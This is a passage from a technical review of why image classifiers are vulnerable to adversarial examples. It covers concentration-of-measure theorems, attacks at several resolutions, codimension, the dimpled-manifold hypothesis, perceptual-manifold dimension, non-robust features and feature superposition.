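|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For the seeds, the geometric mean of the box's sides fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The classes also became more localized relative to the whole collection, whose λ rose from 0.43 to 2.31.

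The exact values are uncertain. A 96 by 96 image has 27,648 dimensions, and a box in that many dimensions has zero volume unless it contains more than 27,648 images. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so the team made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. With so few images per dimension, the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. For independent, normally distributed data, this would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 by 96 pixels and 0.03 at 32 by 32. Altered copies are not independent, so the error could be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion about the theorem.

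For the seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, changing each value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with squared length 27,648 × (8/255)², or 27.2, and multiplying by π gives 85. A class inside a box with λ = 2.91 has a peak density of at least $e^{2.91 \times 27{,}648}$, or about $e^{80{,}456}$. In the bound, the size of the perturbation contributes −85 to the exponent and localization contributes +80,456. The theorem's lower bound on the probability is therefore far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The two terms would cancel only if each value changed by about 0.96 of its range.

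The proof that adversarial examples must exist does not apply to localized data, but this does not show that a robust classifier is possible. Whether one is possible also depends on how well separated the classes are, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to assess for real images.

### Attacks at four resolutions

The team then measured vulnerability directly at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They tested MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a CLIP encoder followed by a small trained classifier. Each design had an ordinary version, one with adversarial training, one that compressed images as JPEGs before classifying them, and one that removed noise from the images. Each version had a separate model for each resolution and set of images, 192 models in all.

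They ran an untargeted gradient attack on each correctly classified test image, stopping as soon as the label changed, and recorded the mean squared error needed to mislead a model on 90% of these images. The table gives this error for the most robust model at each resolution, along with the squared length of the perturbation, which is the error multiplied by the number of values.

| Images | Measure | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
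|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared error, millionths | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| | Total squared length | 8.2 | 4.9 | 14.5 | 20.7 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared error, millionths | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| | Total squared length | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.0 | 27.2 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared error, millionths | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| | Total squared length | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The error per value fell in every row, by factors of about 15, 6 and 22 between the smallest and largest images. For the food photographs, the typical change (the square root of the mean squared error) fell from 4.5 steps out of 255 to 1.9. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension rises. Models for larger images also made fewer mistakes on unaltered images, so they could still be more accurate overall at the smallest perturbations.

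### Error per pixel and total length

Whether larger images are easier to attack depends on how the perturbation is measured. An image with 400 pixels per side has 39 times as many values as one with 64. For the most robust models, the error per value fell by a smaller factor than that, so the total squared length of the perturbation rose, by factors of 2.5, 7 and 1.8. By that measure, the larger images were harder to attack.

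Error per value is closer to what a viewer might notice, while total length is the distance used in the concentration theorems. For inputs that are spread out, the total length needed to reach an adversarial example stays the same in any dimension, so the error per value would fall 39-fold. The square-root law for untrained networks gives the same figure. If larger images were only enlarged copies of smaller ones, fooling the best classifier would take the same error per value at every size. The measured factors of 6 to 22 lie between these two extremes, which suggests that dimension matters for these networks, but much less than the theorems or the square-root law imply.

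The food photographs give the clearest comparison between resolutions, because ResNet-50 with adversarial training was the most robust model at every size. For the seeds, the most robust model was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the other sizes, so part of the sharp drop between 64 and 128 pixels may reflect the change of network. Total squared length rose for all 16 food models, so that result does not depend on which models we choose.

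The image generators are the exception, because total squared length fell for seven of the eight MobileNet and ResNet-50 versions and hardly changed for the other. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the error per value fell 132-fold, far more than 39-fold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger where a classifier relies on weak cues. A generator may leave traces in fine detail, which shrinking the image to 64 pixels would remove. At 400 pixels, a network can learn from those traces, and an attacker can erase them with very small changes. Changing the resolution therefore changes both the information in an image and its dimension, and these experiments cannot separate the two effects.

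Some of the perturbations are too small to save in an ordinary image file, which stores pixel values in whole steps from 0 to 255. For the ordinary ResNet-50 on the largest ResynthDB images, the typical change was 0.06 of a step. Rounding would erase nearly all of such a change if it were spread over the picture, so a practical attack would need a different and probably larger perturbation.

### The cost of choosing the wrong answer

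Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended Shafahi's theorem to targeted attacks. Suppose the target label fills a share $V_0$ of the cube. Applying concentration twice, as in the argument about error regions, shows that the attacker needs an extra Euclidean distance of at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

For a label that fills a thousandth of the cube, this is 1.5. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 12.2, so choosing the target adds about 12% to that length. The percentage is smaller for larger images. This theorem also requires classes with a limited peak density, so localization undermines it too.

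In the experiments, targeted attacks always needed a larger error than untargeted ones. These are the ratios, averaged over target labels:

| Images | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

The ratio fell for the seeds and the food, as the theorem predicts, but for the image generators it ended higher than it began. The team attributes the irregular values to numerical fluctuations, because the perturbations there are extremely small. For the hardest target label, the ratios at 400 pixels were 3.2, 4.4 and 6.5.

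The gap in error per value also shrank as resolution increased for all three sets, which the team sees as agreeing with the theorem. But in Euclidean length, the gap for the food photographs grew from about 1.7 to 3.2, and the theorem's extra distance does not depend on dimension. The trend in the ratios is therefore better evidence for the theorem than the shrinking gap.

These classifiers have only 10 to 30 labels. A vision-language model can give far more answers, and the images that produce one exact description may fill a tiny share of the cube. If that share were one part in $10^{100}$, the extra distance would be 8.6, about 70% of the 12.2 above. This may be one reason targeted attacks on vision-language models succeed much less often than untargeted ones.

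### When the model's input size stays the same

The CLIP models in these experiments are the closest to a vision-language model. Unlike the others, they resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it, so the encoder always receives 150,528 values, while the attacker controls 12,288 values at the lowest resolution and 480,000 at the highest.

The error per value needed to mislead the ordinary CLIP model on food photographs still fell 6.5-fold between those resolutions, which a larger network input cannot explain. At 64 pixels per side, enlargement spreads each pixel over about 12 of the encoder's pixels, so the attacker can add only coarse patterns. At 256 pixels and above, the attacker controls more values than the encoder receives. This freedom to add fine patterns may explain the trend, but the larger photographs also show more detail, and the classifier trained on them may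 have learned to depend on that detail. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by attacking the 400-pixel photographs with perturbations made of uniform blocks, which would reduce the attacker's freedom without changing the detail in the photographs.

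## Directions that natural images never use

Localized classes fill almost none of the space of possible images, so training data do not determine how a classifier labels images in the rest of that space. Several explanations of adversarial examples start from this fact.

Suppose the data are points on a line drawn on a sheet of paper, with red points on the left half and blue points on the right. The paper has two dimensions, but the points vary only along the line, so the line's intrinsic dimension is 1. Any boundary that crosses the line at its midpoint classifies every point correctly, whether it crosses at a right angle or runs almost along the line. In the second case, as with Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries, a small step off the line takes a point to the wrong side. The same is true of data on a flat sheet hanging in a room, which vary in two directions but not in the third.

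Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, use the line to distinguish two kinds of attack. An attack that moves a point along the line has to turn a red point into a blue one, and a person would change the label too. An attack that moves it off the line only has to cross the network's boundary in a place where no training example fixed the boundary's position.

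Natural images also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixel values. Haldar and colleagues applied three standard estimators of intrinsic dimension to CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values each, and got results between 9 and 32. For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixel values each, the estimates ranged from 13 to 38.

### Codimension

The codimension of a set of images is the input dimension *d* minus the intrinsic dimension *k*, or the number of directions left over. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that high codimension is a key reason adversarial examples are so common.

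A classifier withstands every perturbation of length ε only if it is right everywhere within ε of the data. This region is a tube around the data, and it extends in all *d* dimensions even if the data are a curve or a flat sheet. Training examples settle less and less of the tube as *d* grows. For a sheet of area *A* with *n* training points, the balls of radius ε around those points fill at most this share of the tube:

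$$\frac{2\pi}{d} \cdot \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{A}$$

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this with two parallel 20-by-20 squares that are 2 units apart and belong to different classes. They placed 450 training points so that balls of radius 1 cover both squares completely. By the formula, the same balls fill at most 35% of the tube in 10 dimensions and 0.7% in 500.

Unused directions are harmless to a classifier that ignores them. On this problem, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, withstood every attack at every codimension (the number of directions the data never use). Moving an input by a distance *t* in one of those directions adds *t*² to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest point stays the closest. Neural networks became easier to attack as the codimension rose, even after training on perturbed points,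 so they evidently did not ignore the unused directions.

A second test placed two circles, one inside the other, in spaces of increasing dimension, and ordinary networks again became steadily less robust. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also found that nearly all the perturbations were close to perpendicular to the circles, which they take as support for their account. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many random directions are also close to perpendicular. At codimension 10, 97% of the perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular, compared with about 41% of random directions. At codimension 500, 93% of the perturbations were within that range, but so is practically every random direction.

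### Adding pixels that carry no information

Haldar and colleagues raised the codimension of handwritten digit images without changing the digits by putting a uniform grey border around them. In one example, this increased the number of values per image from 784 to 1,156. The border is the same for every image, so it adds input dimensions but no information. As the border widened, smaller perturbations were enough to mislead networks trained on the padded digits. The Euclidean length needed fell at first and then levelled off.

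A blank border can make a model vulnerable to small pixel changes for the same reason as the copied pixels in enlarged images. Every border value is always 0.5, so ordinary training changes all of a unit's border weights by the same amount, and the random differences between them remain. With the usual starting weights, moving each of the 372 border values by 8/255, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, would shift the unit's output by about 0.27.

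Leftover starting weights are probably not the whole cause. In simulations by Haldar and colleagues, smaller starting weights and a penalty on large weights helped only slightly. Their theorem for fully trained two-layer networks does not depend on the starting weights. It assumes that each cluster of training images has a constant offset in the unused directions. The network relies on these offsets as it would on a built-in constant, and an attacker can change them. As unused directions are added, the theorem's bound on the Euclidean length of such an attack levels off, while its bound on the largest change to any one value falls towards zero.

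The team also trained networks to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of churches at three resolutions. The estimated intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 at 64 by 64 pixels to 31 at 320 by 320, although the number of values rose 25-fold. All the networks were about 99% accurate, but those for larger images were more vulnerable at the same maximum-norm budget. Larger photographs also contain finer detail, so this test, like the tests at four resolutions, isolates the effect of the extra pixels less well than the grey border does.

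### A boundary that clings to the images

Neither study explains in detail how training would bring a boundary so close to the data. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that this happens in two phases. It models natural images as a thin sheet in the space of all images, and the boundary between two classes as a second, flexible sheet.

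Before training, the boundary lies at a random angle. Each training step pulls it mainly towards images on its wrong side, so it soon lies close to the sheet of images. Training then makes shallow dimples in the boundary, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. The dimples can stay shallow if the network's confidence changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. An attacker can then push an image across the boundary by moving it a tiny distance in that direction.

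This would explain why many perturbations look like static, since they point away from the sheet of images rather than towards pictures of the target. To test the idea, Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it, then split perturbations into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part almost changed the label by itself, while the part along the sheet hardly affected the network's scores. Yet only the part along the sheet made sense to a person. It opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2, and coloured the grass around an aeroplane blue to suggest a ship at sea.

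The part of the attack along the sheet was also much smaller, so its weak effect is not surprising. In a better test, the whole attack had to stay along the sheet, and such attacks needed much larger changes to mislead the model than attacks that left the sheet.

The evidence for the two phases is clearest in two- or three-dimensional problems, where one can draw the boundary. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. The distance was already small before training, as the theorems about random networks predict, so in high dimensions training can bring the boundary only a little closer to the images.

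Shamir and colleagues do not settle why perturbations transfer between networks, but suggest that the shared sheet of natural images may be the reason. O-Attack's perturbations contain outlines of the target scene, which fits this explanation only if they lie along the sheet more than ordinary perturbations do. Researchers could check this by splitting O-Attack's perturbations in the same way.

### How many directions a class fills

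The dimpled boundary describes the space right next to natural images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the whole space and ask how much of it a network assigns to each concept. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class *c* as the set of all images to which it gives that class with high confidence, usually above 90%:

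$$\{x \in [0,1]^d : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

No one can list every image that a model confidently assigns to a class, so researchers sampled the set. They started each sample from random noise and followed the gradient to raise the model's probability for the class, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, until its confidence passed a threshold. They drew up to a million samples per class and estimated the set's dimension in two ways.

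The participation ratio uses the variances $v_1$ to $v_d$ of the samples along their principal components:

$$\frac{(v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_d)^2}{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_d^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If they vary equally in every direction, it is *d*.

The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The more dimensions a set has, the closer the two distances are. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 3.5% farther away than the first, and in 500 dimensions only 0.14%. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, so this method gives only a lower bound for the networks.

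| Model and input | Values in the input | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, natural images | Neighbour estimate, network | Neighbour estimate, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
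| CLIP, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used the set of images whose similarity to a caption, such as "a photo of a bedroom", is at least 0.6. The set for a caption of random letters, beginning "kjdbfkw", had about as many dimensions as the sets for real captions, and samples from all the sets looked like static.

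Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the team concludes that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a concept than people do. They call this exponential misalignment and propose that it causes adversarial examples, because if the set of images a network confidently labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, every picture of a dog must lie close to it.

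### Distance to a set with many dimensions

They illustrate the last step with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. Suppose the set is an ellipsoid with *k* dimensions in a space of *d* dimensions, with its centre at a random point of the cube. If *R* is the root mean square of its radii, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{d - k}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{k}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

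The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which adds 1/6. The second applies when the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. With *d* = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance from the image to an ellipsoid of 20 dimensions is 509, close to the average of 512 between two random images. With 3,060 dimensions, the first term falls to 2 and the second adds about 11, which is too low because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a ball. In the team's simulations, the squared distance to an ellipsoid of full dimension is about 50.

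A squared distance of 50 is still well beyond the usual limit on perturbation size. Changing all 3,072 values by the maximum of 8/255 gives a squared length of 3.0, so the perturbation would have to be about four times as long. The ellipsoid explains why a set with more dimensions tends to be nearer, but not why it is near enough for an invisible change to reach it.

Salvatore and colleagues also measured real networks, using 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench. The least robust had no resistance to attack, and the most robust had an accuracy above 70% under attack. The more robust the network, the fewer dimensions its sets had, down to an average participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from static rose from nearly zero to about 600. A smaller group of ImageNet classifiers showed the same two trends.

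Samples from one network with 43% robust accuracy still looked like noise, and its participation ratios ran from about 1,400 to 3,000. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, a few classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and some of their samples were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

### What samples that start from noise can show

The estimates are very high partly because of how the images were sampled. Each search starts from an image of static. If a network's "cat" set lies close to every such image, each search ends near its starting point, and the samples vary almost as the static does. A million images of pure static would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063 out of 3,072, and the measured figure for the standard classifier is about 3,060. For ImageNet-sized images, pure static would score about 130,800, and the ResNet-50 result is just over 130,000. We should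 therefore expect the estimate to be correlated with the distance from static, since the two are not independent measurements.

A set can also have a high estimate without making a classifier vulnerable, because a set that is close to static can still be far from real images. Suppose a program distinguishes all-white images from all-black ones, and answers "white" with confidence whenever the average pixel value is above 0.6. Static averages almost exactly 0.5, so the search would brighten each sample slightly and stop. The samples would still vary in nearly all 3,072 directions, while the real images of each class hardly vary at all. Yet an attacker would have to lower the average value of a white image by 0.4 before the program stopped answering "white" with confidence.

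Salvatore and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the searches for the "truck" class, starting from photographs. Across networks, the distance from photographs closely followed the distance from static and was always slightly shorter. Real networks therefore differ from the black-and-white program. But the distance from a photograph of something else to the "truck" set is the size of a confident targeted attack, so this check confirms that the networks are vulnerable but doesn't show that dimension is the cause.

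The comparison with people is also uneven, because photographs of cats vary in only about 10 to 20 ways, but people recognise many images that no camera produced. They can still see a cat under faint static, and the static can vary in all 3,072 directions. The set of images that people would call a cat must therefore be much larger than the set of cat photographs, though people would still reject nearly all the samples that networks classify as cats. Dimension is also an unreliable guide to volume. The boxes around the vegetable-seed classes extended in all 27,648 directions but filled a vanishingly small share of the cube.

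In CLIP, ordinary photographs score about 0.3 with a matching short caption, and white noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6 to stay well above the noise level, so CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom" excludes practically all photographs of bedrooms. The result for the caption of random letters suggests that the size of these sets depends more on how CLIP responds to unnatural images in general than on what it has learned about bedrooms.

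Robust classifiers typically reach only 60% to 70% confidence on test images they classify correctly, well below the 90% threshold, whereas standard ones often reach 95% or more. A search on a robust network therefore has to push confidence well above the network's usual level on real photographs, which alone would lengthen the distances. Setting each network's threshold at its own typical confidence would remove this problem.

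The trend across the 18 networks is a correlation, and smaller gradients could explain both the higher robust accuracy and the lower estimated dimension. Training on perturbed images shrinks a network's gradients, which makes the network harder to attack. Smaller gradients also mean that a search from static must travel farther to reach the threshold, and a longer search replaces more of the static with patterns that the samples share, which lowers the estimated dimension. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional sets, so the trend was a real prediction of their hypothesis, though gradient size predicts it as well. A direct test would train networks to reduce the dimension of these sets by some other means and check whether robust accuracy rises.

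### Slices through photographs

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that starts from a training image of another class instead of from static. It searches for the target class only within a random flat slice through that image. In a space of *d* dimensions, two flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least *d*, as a line and a plane do in a room. If a slice of *m* dimensions is just large enough to reach the class, the class has an effective dimension of about *d* − *m*.

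For a standard CIFAR-10 network, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, so every class had an effective dimension above 3,000. The high estimates therefore don't depend on starting from static. They still depend on distance, because a set closer to the starting image spans a wider angle from it and so counts as larger. The search also didn't limit how much the image could change.

In 2022, Fort and colleagues found that classes had higher dimension in wider networks, in networks with more training data, and in networks that coped better with random noise and 15 kinds of image damage. This is the opposite of the trend across the 18 networks, where higher dimension went with greater vulnerability. The findings can both be true, since resisting random damage is different from resisting computed perturbations, but together they make it hard to treat high dimension as a defect in itself.

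### One perturbation, many chosen labels

Another way to study the space around images is to count how many images a single perturbation can move to chosen labels. A universal perturbation changes the labels of most images but pushes many of them to the same few labels. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) searched for a single perturbation that gives each image in a batch its own randomly chosen label, by minimising the average loss over the batch. On a ResNet-50 with 1,000 labels and inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, the search succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. The pixel changes were well above the usual 8/255.

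Fort uses this to estimate how many decision regions surround an image. Suppose a random perturbation moves each image into a region with a random label. With *C* possible labels, the chance that all *n* images get their intended labels is $(1/C)^n$, so about $C^n$ regions must be within reach for one perturbation to succeed. With 1,000 labels and 160 images, that is $10^{480}$. Fort's own estimate is looser, 10 to a power in the hundreds, and he concludes that a defender could never add all the misclassified neighbours of an image to the training data.

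The experiment shows that an enormous number of label combinations are possible for a batch, but not that each image has that many separate regions around it. If the perturbations that mislead different images are nearly perpendicular and don't interfere, an attacker could add up 160 of them, and the sum would be about √160, or 12.6, times as long as one. Each image would then need only one nearby region per label, a thousand in all. Adding perturbations together would also explain why the changes were so large.

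Input dimension matters under either reading, because a space with more dimensions allows more perpendicular perturbations. Fort found that one perturbation could relabel more images at higher resolutions, with smaller changes to each pixel value. The attack worked as well on random noise as on photographs, so it doesn't depend on features specific to natural images.

Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels were easier to attack in this way than networks trained on true labels. But in the slice experiments, shuffled labels had given classes a lower dimension. If networks were vulnerable because their classes were high-dimensional, shuffled labels should have made them harder to attack.

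## What a perturbation activates inside the model

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that perturbations contain patterns that help a network classify ordinary photographs. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie only in directions that natural images hardly use, since a perturbation would then exploit an error in the network and contain no information about real pictures.

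### Weak patterns that predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f*, scaled to average zero over all images, is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, so its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker perturbs every image, within the budget, to make *y* · *f*(*x*) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

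An invented example shows how such a feature can exist. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values is on average 2/255 brighter in one class and 2/255 darker in the other, with independent random variation of 0.2 on top. Guessing the class from one value is right 51.6% of the time, while guessing from the average of all the values is right 98.5% of the time, including on new images. An attacker who shifts every value by 4/255 toward the other class reduces the second rule's accuracy to 1.5%. People would never notice the pattern, but training a network only for accuracy would not prevent it from using the pattern.

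### Training on the wrong labels

To find out whether real perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 to 95.3% accuracy. They then chose a target label for each training image and computed a perturbation that made the network give that label. The perturbation's Euclidean length was at most 0.5, or about 2.3 steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly. They labeled each altered image with its target, so the new training set looked full of mistakes to a person.

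They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. When they had picked the targets at random, the network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

In a second version, each class took the next label in the list, so all the birds were labelled "cat" and all the cats "deer". A network that learned from what people see would label an ordinary cat "deer". The new network gave such shifted answers on only 16.2% of test photographs and the correct answer on 43.7%. During training, the label "cat" had appeared only on pictures of birds perturbed towards "cat". Those perturbations must therefore contain something that also occurs in real photographs of cats, and the network relied on it more than on the visible bird.

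The results on nine groups of ImageNet animals were higher, at 87.9% and 64.4%, but they are harder to interpret. More than half of the classes in that set are dogs, so a network might score well by predicting "dog" often.

As a check, the team repeated the second version with perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network. The new network then gave the shifted label on 65.5% of photographs and the correct one on 5.8%, so it had learned from the visible content. The useful patterns therefore came from what ordinary networks respond to.

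These results are hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that adversarial examples come from overfitting, because patterns that one network learned by accident in training would not help another network recognise new photographs.

### Perturbations with nothing to teach

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal Distill, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier that could use only ten features he had shown to be robust. When trained on the images with random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so robust features may explain part of the 63.3% result for those images. When trained on the images with shifted labels, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result for the shifted labels is therefore stronger evidence for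 non-robust features.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, using its wrong answers as their labels. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on correctly labelled photographs. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, so the second network partly copies it.

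Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that copying is compatible with their view. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will call a horse on grass a frog, and a second network trained on that mistake will learn that green suggests a frog. The second network does well on new photographs only because the association it copied is useful for classifying them.

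Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make perturbations without useful patterns. His attack lowered one network's loss for the target label while also lowering ten other networks' loss for the correct label. It therefore favoured changes that misled only the first network. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, at a budget of 8/255:

| | Ordinary perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
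|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered images: correct answers on ordinary photographs | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered images: shifted answers on ordinary photographs | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Within the same budget, nearly every image thus has some adversarial examples that contain patterns other networks also use and others that exploit quirks of a single network. The result also weakens the copying explanation, because the second network learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's images, even though they matched the first network's answers almost as reliably as the ordinary ones did.

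Nakkiran also built a problem that he argues has no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with slight random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to almost half the distance from black to white. When a network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of only 0.5% of that distance altered its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

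Engstrom and colleagues accept that such errors exist and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful patterns. They claim that attackers could still exploit the useful patterns even if the errors were removed.

### Useful to some networks and not others

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that networks trained in different ways can't all use non-robust features, as they should be able to if those features were simply part of the data. They made one set of images that kept what an ordinary classifier trained on labelled data responds to, and another that kept what a robust classifier responds to. They then trained networks on each set in four ways: using labels, matching altered views of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise.

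For each training method, Li and colleagues divided its accuracy with each set by its accuracy with natural CIFAR-10 images. In the worst case, the robust set kept 79% of that accuracy and the non-robust set 31%. Attacks likewise transferred poorly between training methods, even when the network design was the same, but well between different designs trained with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

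This narrows the claim without refuting it, because a shortcut that works on new photographs is still a real pattern in them. It also helps explain why attacks computed on CLIP also work on many vision-language models, whose encoders often had similar training on images and captions.

### Three features in two dimensions

These experiments don't show how a network stores its features. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of the network's internal vectors, and of the feature's strength as how far a vector extends in that direction. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more than *n* features must let some of them overlap, which is called superposition. This works well as long as only a few features are active at once, because they then interfere little with one another.

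*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example with three features in two dimensions. Call them cat, dog and horse, with the directions

$$v_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0), \qquad v_{\text{dog}} = (0, 1), \qquad v_{\text{horse}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1)$$

The network multiplies each direction by the evidence for that animal and adds the results to get its internal vector. Its score for each animal is the inner product of that vector with the animal's direction. Suppose a picture contains evidence of 0.45 for a cat, 0.55 for a dog and none for a horse, and an attacker adds a little evidence for a horse:

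| | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Score before | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| Evidence after | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Score after | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.01 |

Adding 0.08 along the horse direction moves the internal vector by (0.057, −0.057), which raises the cat score and lowers the dog score. The network now outputs "cat", even though the attacker did not change the cat or dog evidence, which still favours a dog.

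The most efficient attack changes all three. To move from a source class to a target class, it changes the evidence for each feature *i* in proportion to

$$v_i \cdot (v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{source}})$$

The attacker raises the evidence for a cat by 0.025, lowers the evidence for a dog by 0.025 and raises the evidence for a horse by 0.035, which is just enough to make the cat and dog scores equal. Half of the effect comes from the horse evidence. If the network had three dimensions and stored the features at right angles, horse evidence would not affect the cat and dog scores, and the attacker would have to make the evidence for a cat match the evidence for a dog.

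The arrangement of the directions matters as well as the number of dimensions. If the horse direction were $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, adding horse evidence would raise the cat and dog scores equally, so it would not help change the model's answer from one to the other.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues first tested this in small artificial networks. Each input value counted as evidence for one class, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could recalculate the correct answer after every attack. The networks had to compress their inputs into fewer dimensions than there were classes.

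The perturbations found by projected gradient descent pointed in nearly the same direction as the formula predicts. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. This agreement should occur whether or not the features overlap, because the networks are linear and the formula gives the gradient of the gap between two scores, which is the direction a gradient-based attack follows.

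Changing the amount of overlap is a stronger test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned to store the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions, so the difference does not come from having more classes.

The team then inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores in image classifiers. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the remaining classes. In one example, an attack that changed the network's prediction from "truck" to "car" also pushed it away from "horse" and towards "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a layer of 2 dimensions but only 0.16 with 10, enough for one dimension per class.

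Overlap in this layer explains the pattern of an attack better than it explains why the attack works. Widening the layer from 2 dimensions to 10 removed most of the overlap and raised accuracy on unaltered images from 58% to 89%, but accuracy under attack at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The main weakness must lie elsewhere, perhaps in overlaps within earlier layers, which this test did not measure.

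Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and say that superposition may be the main weakness only in networks with little spare capacity.

### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

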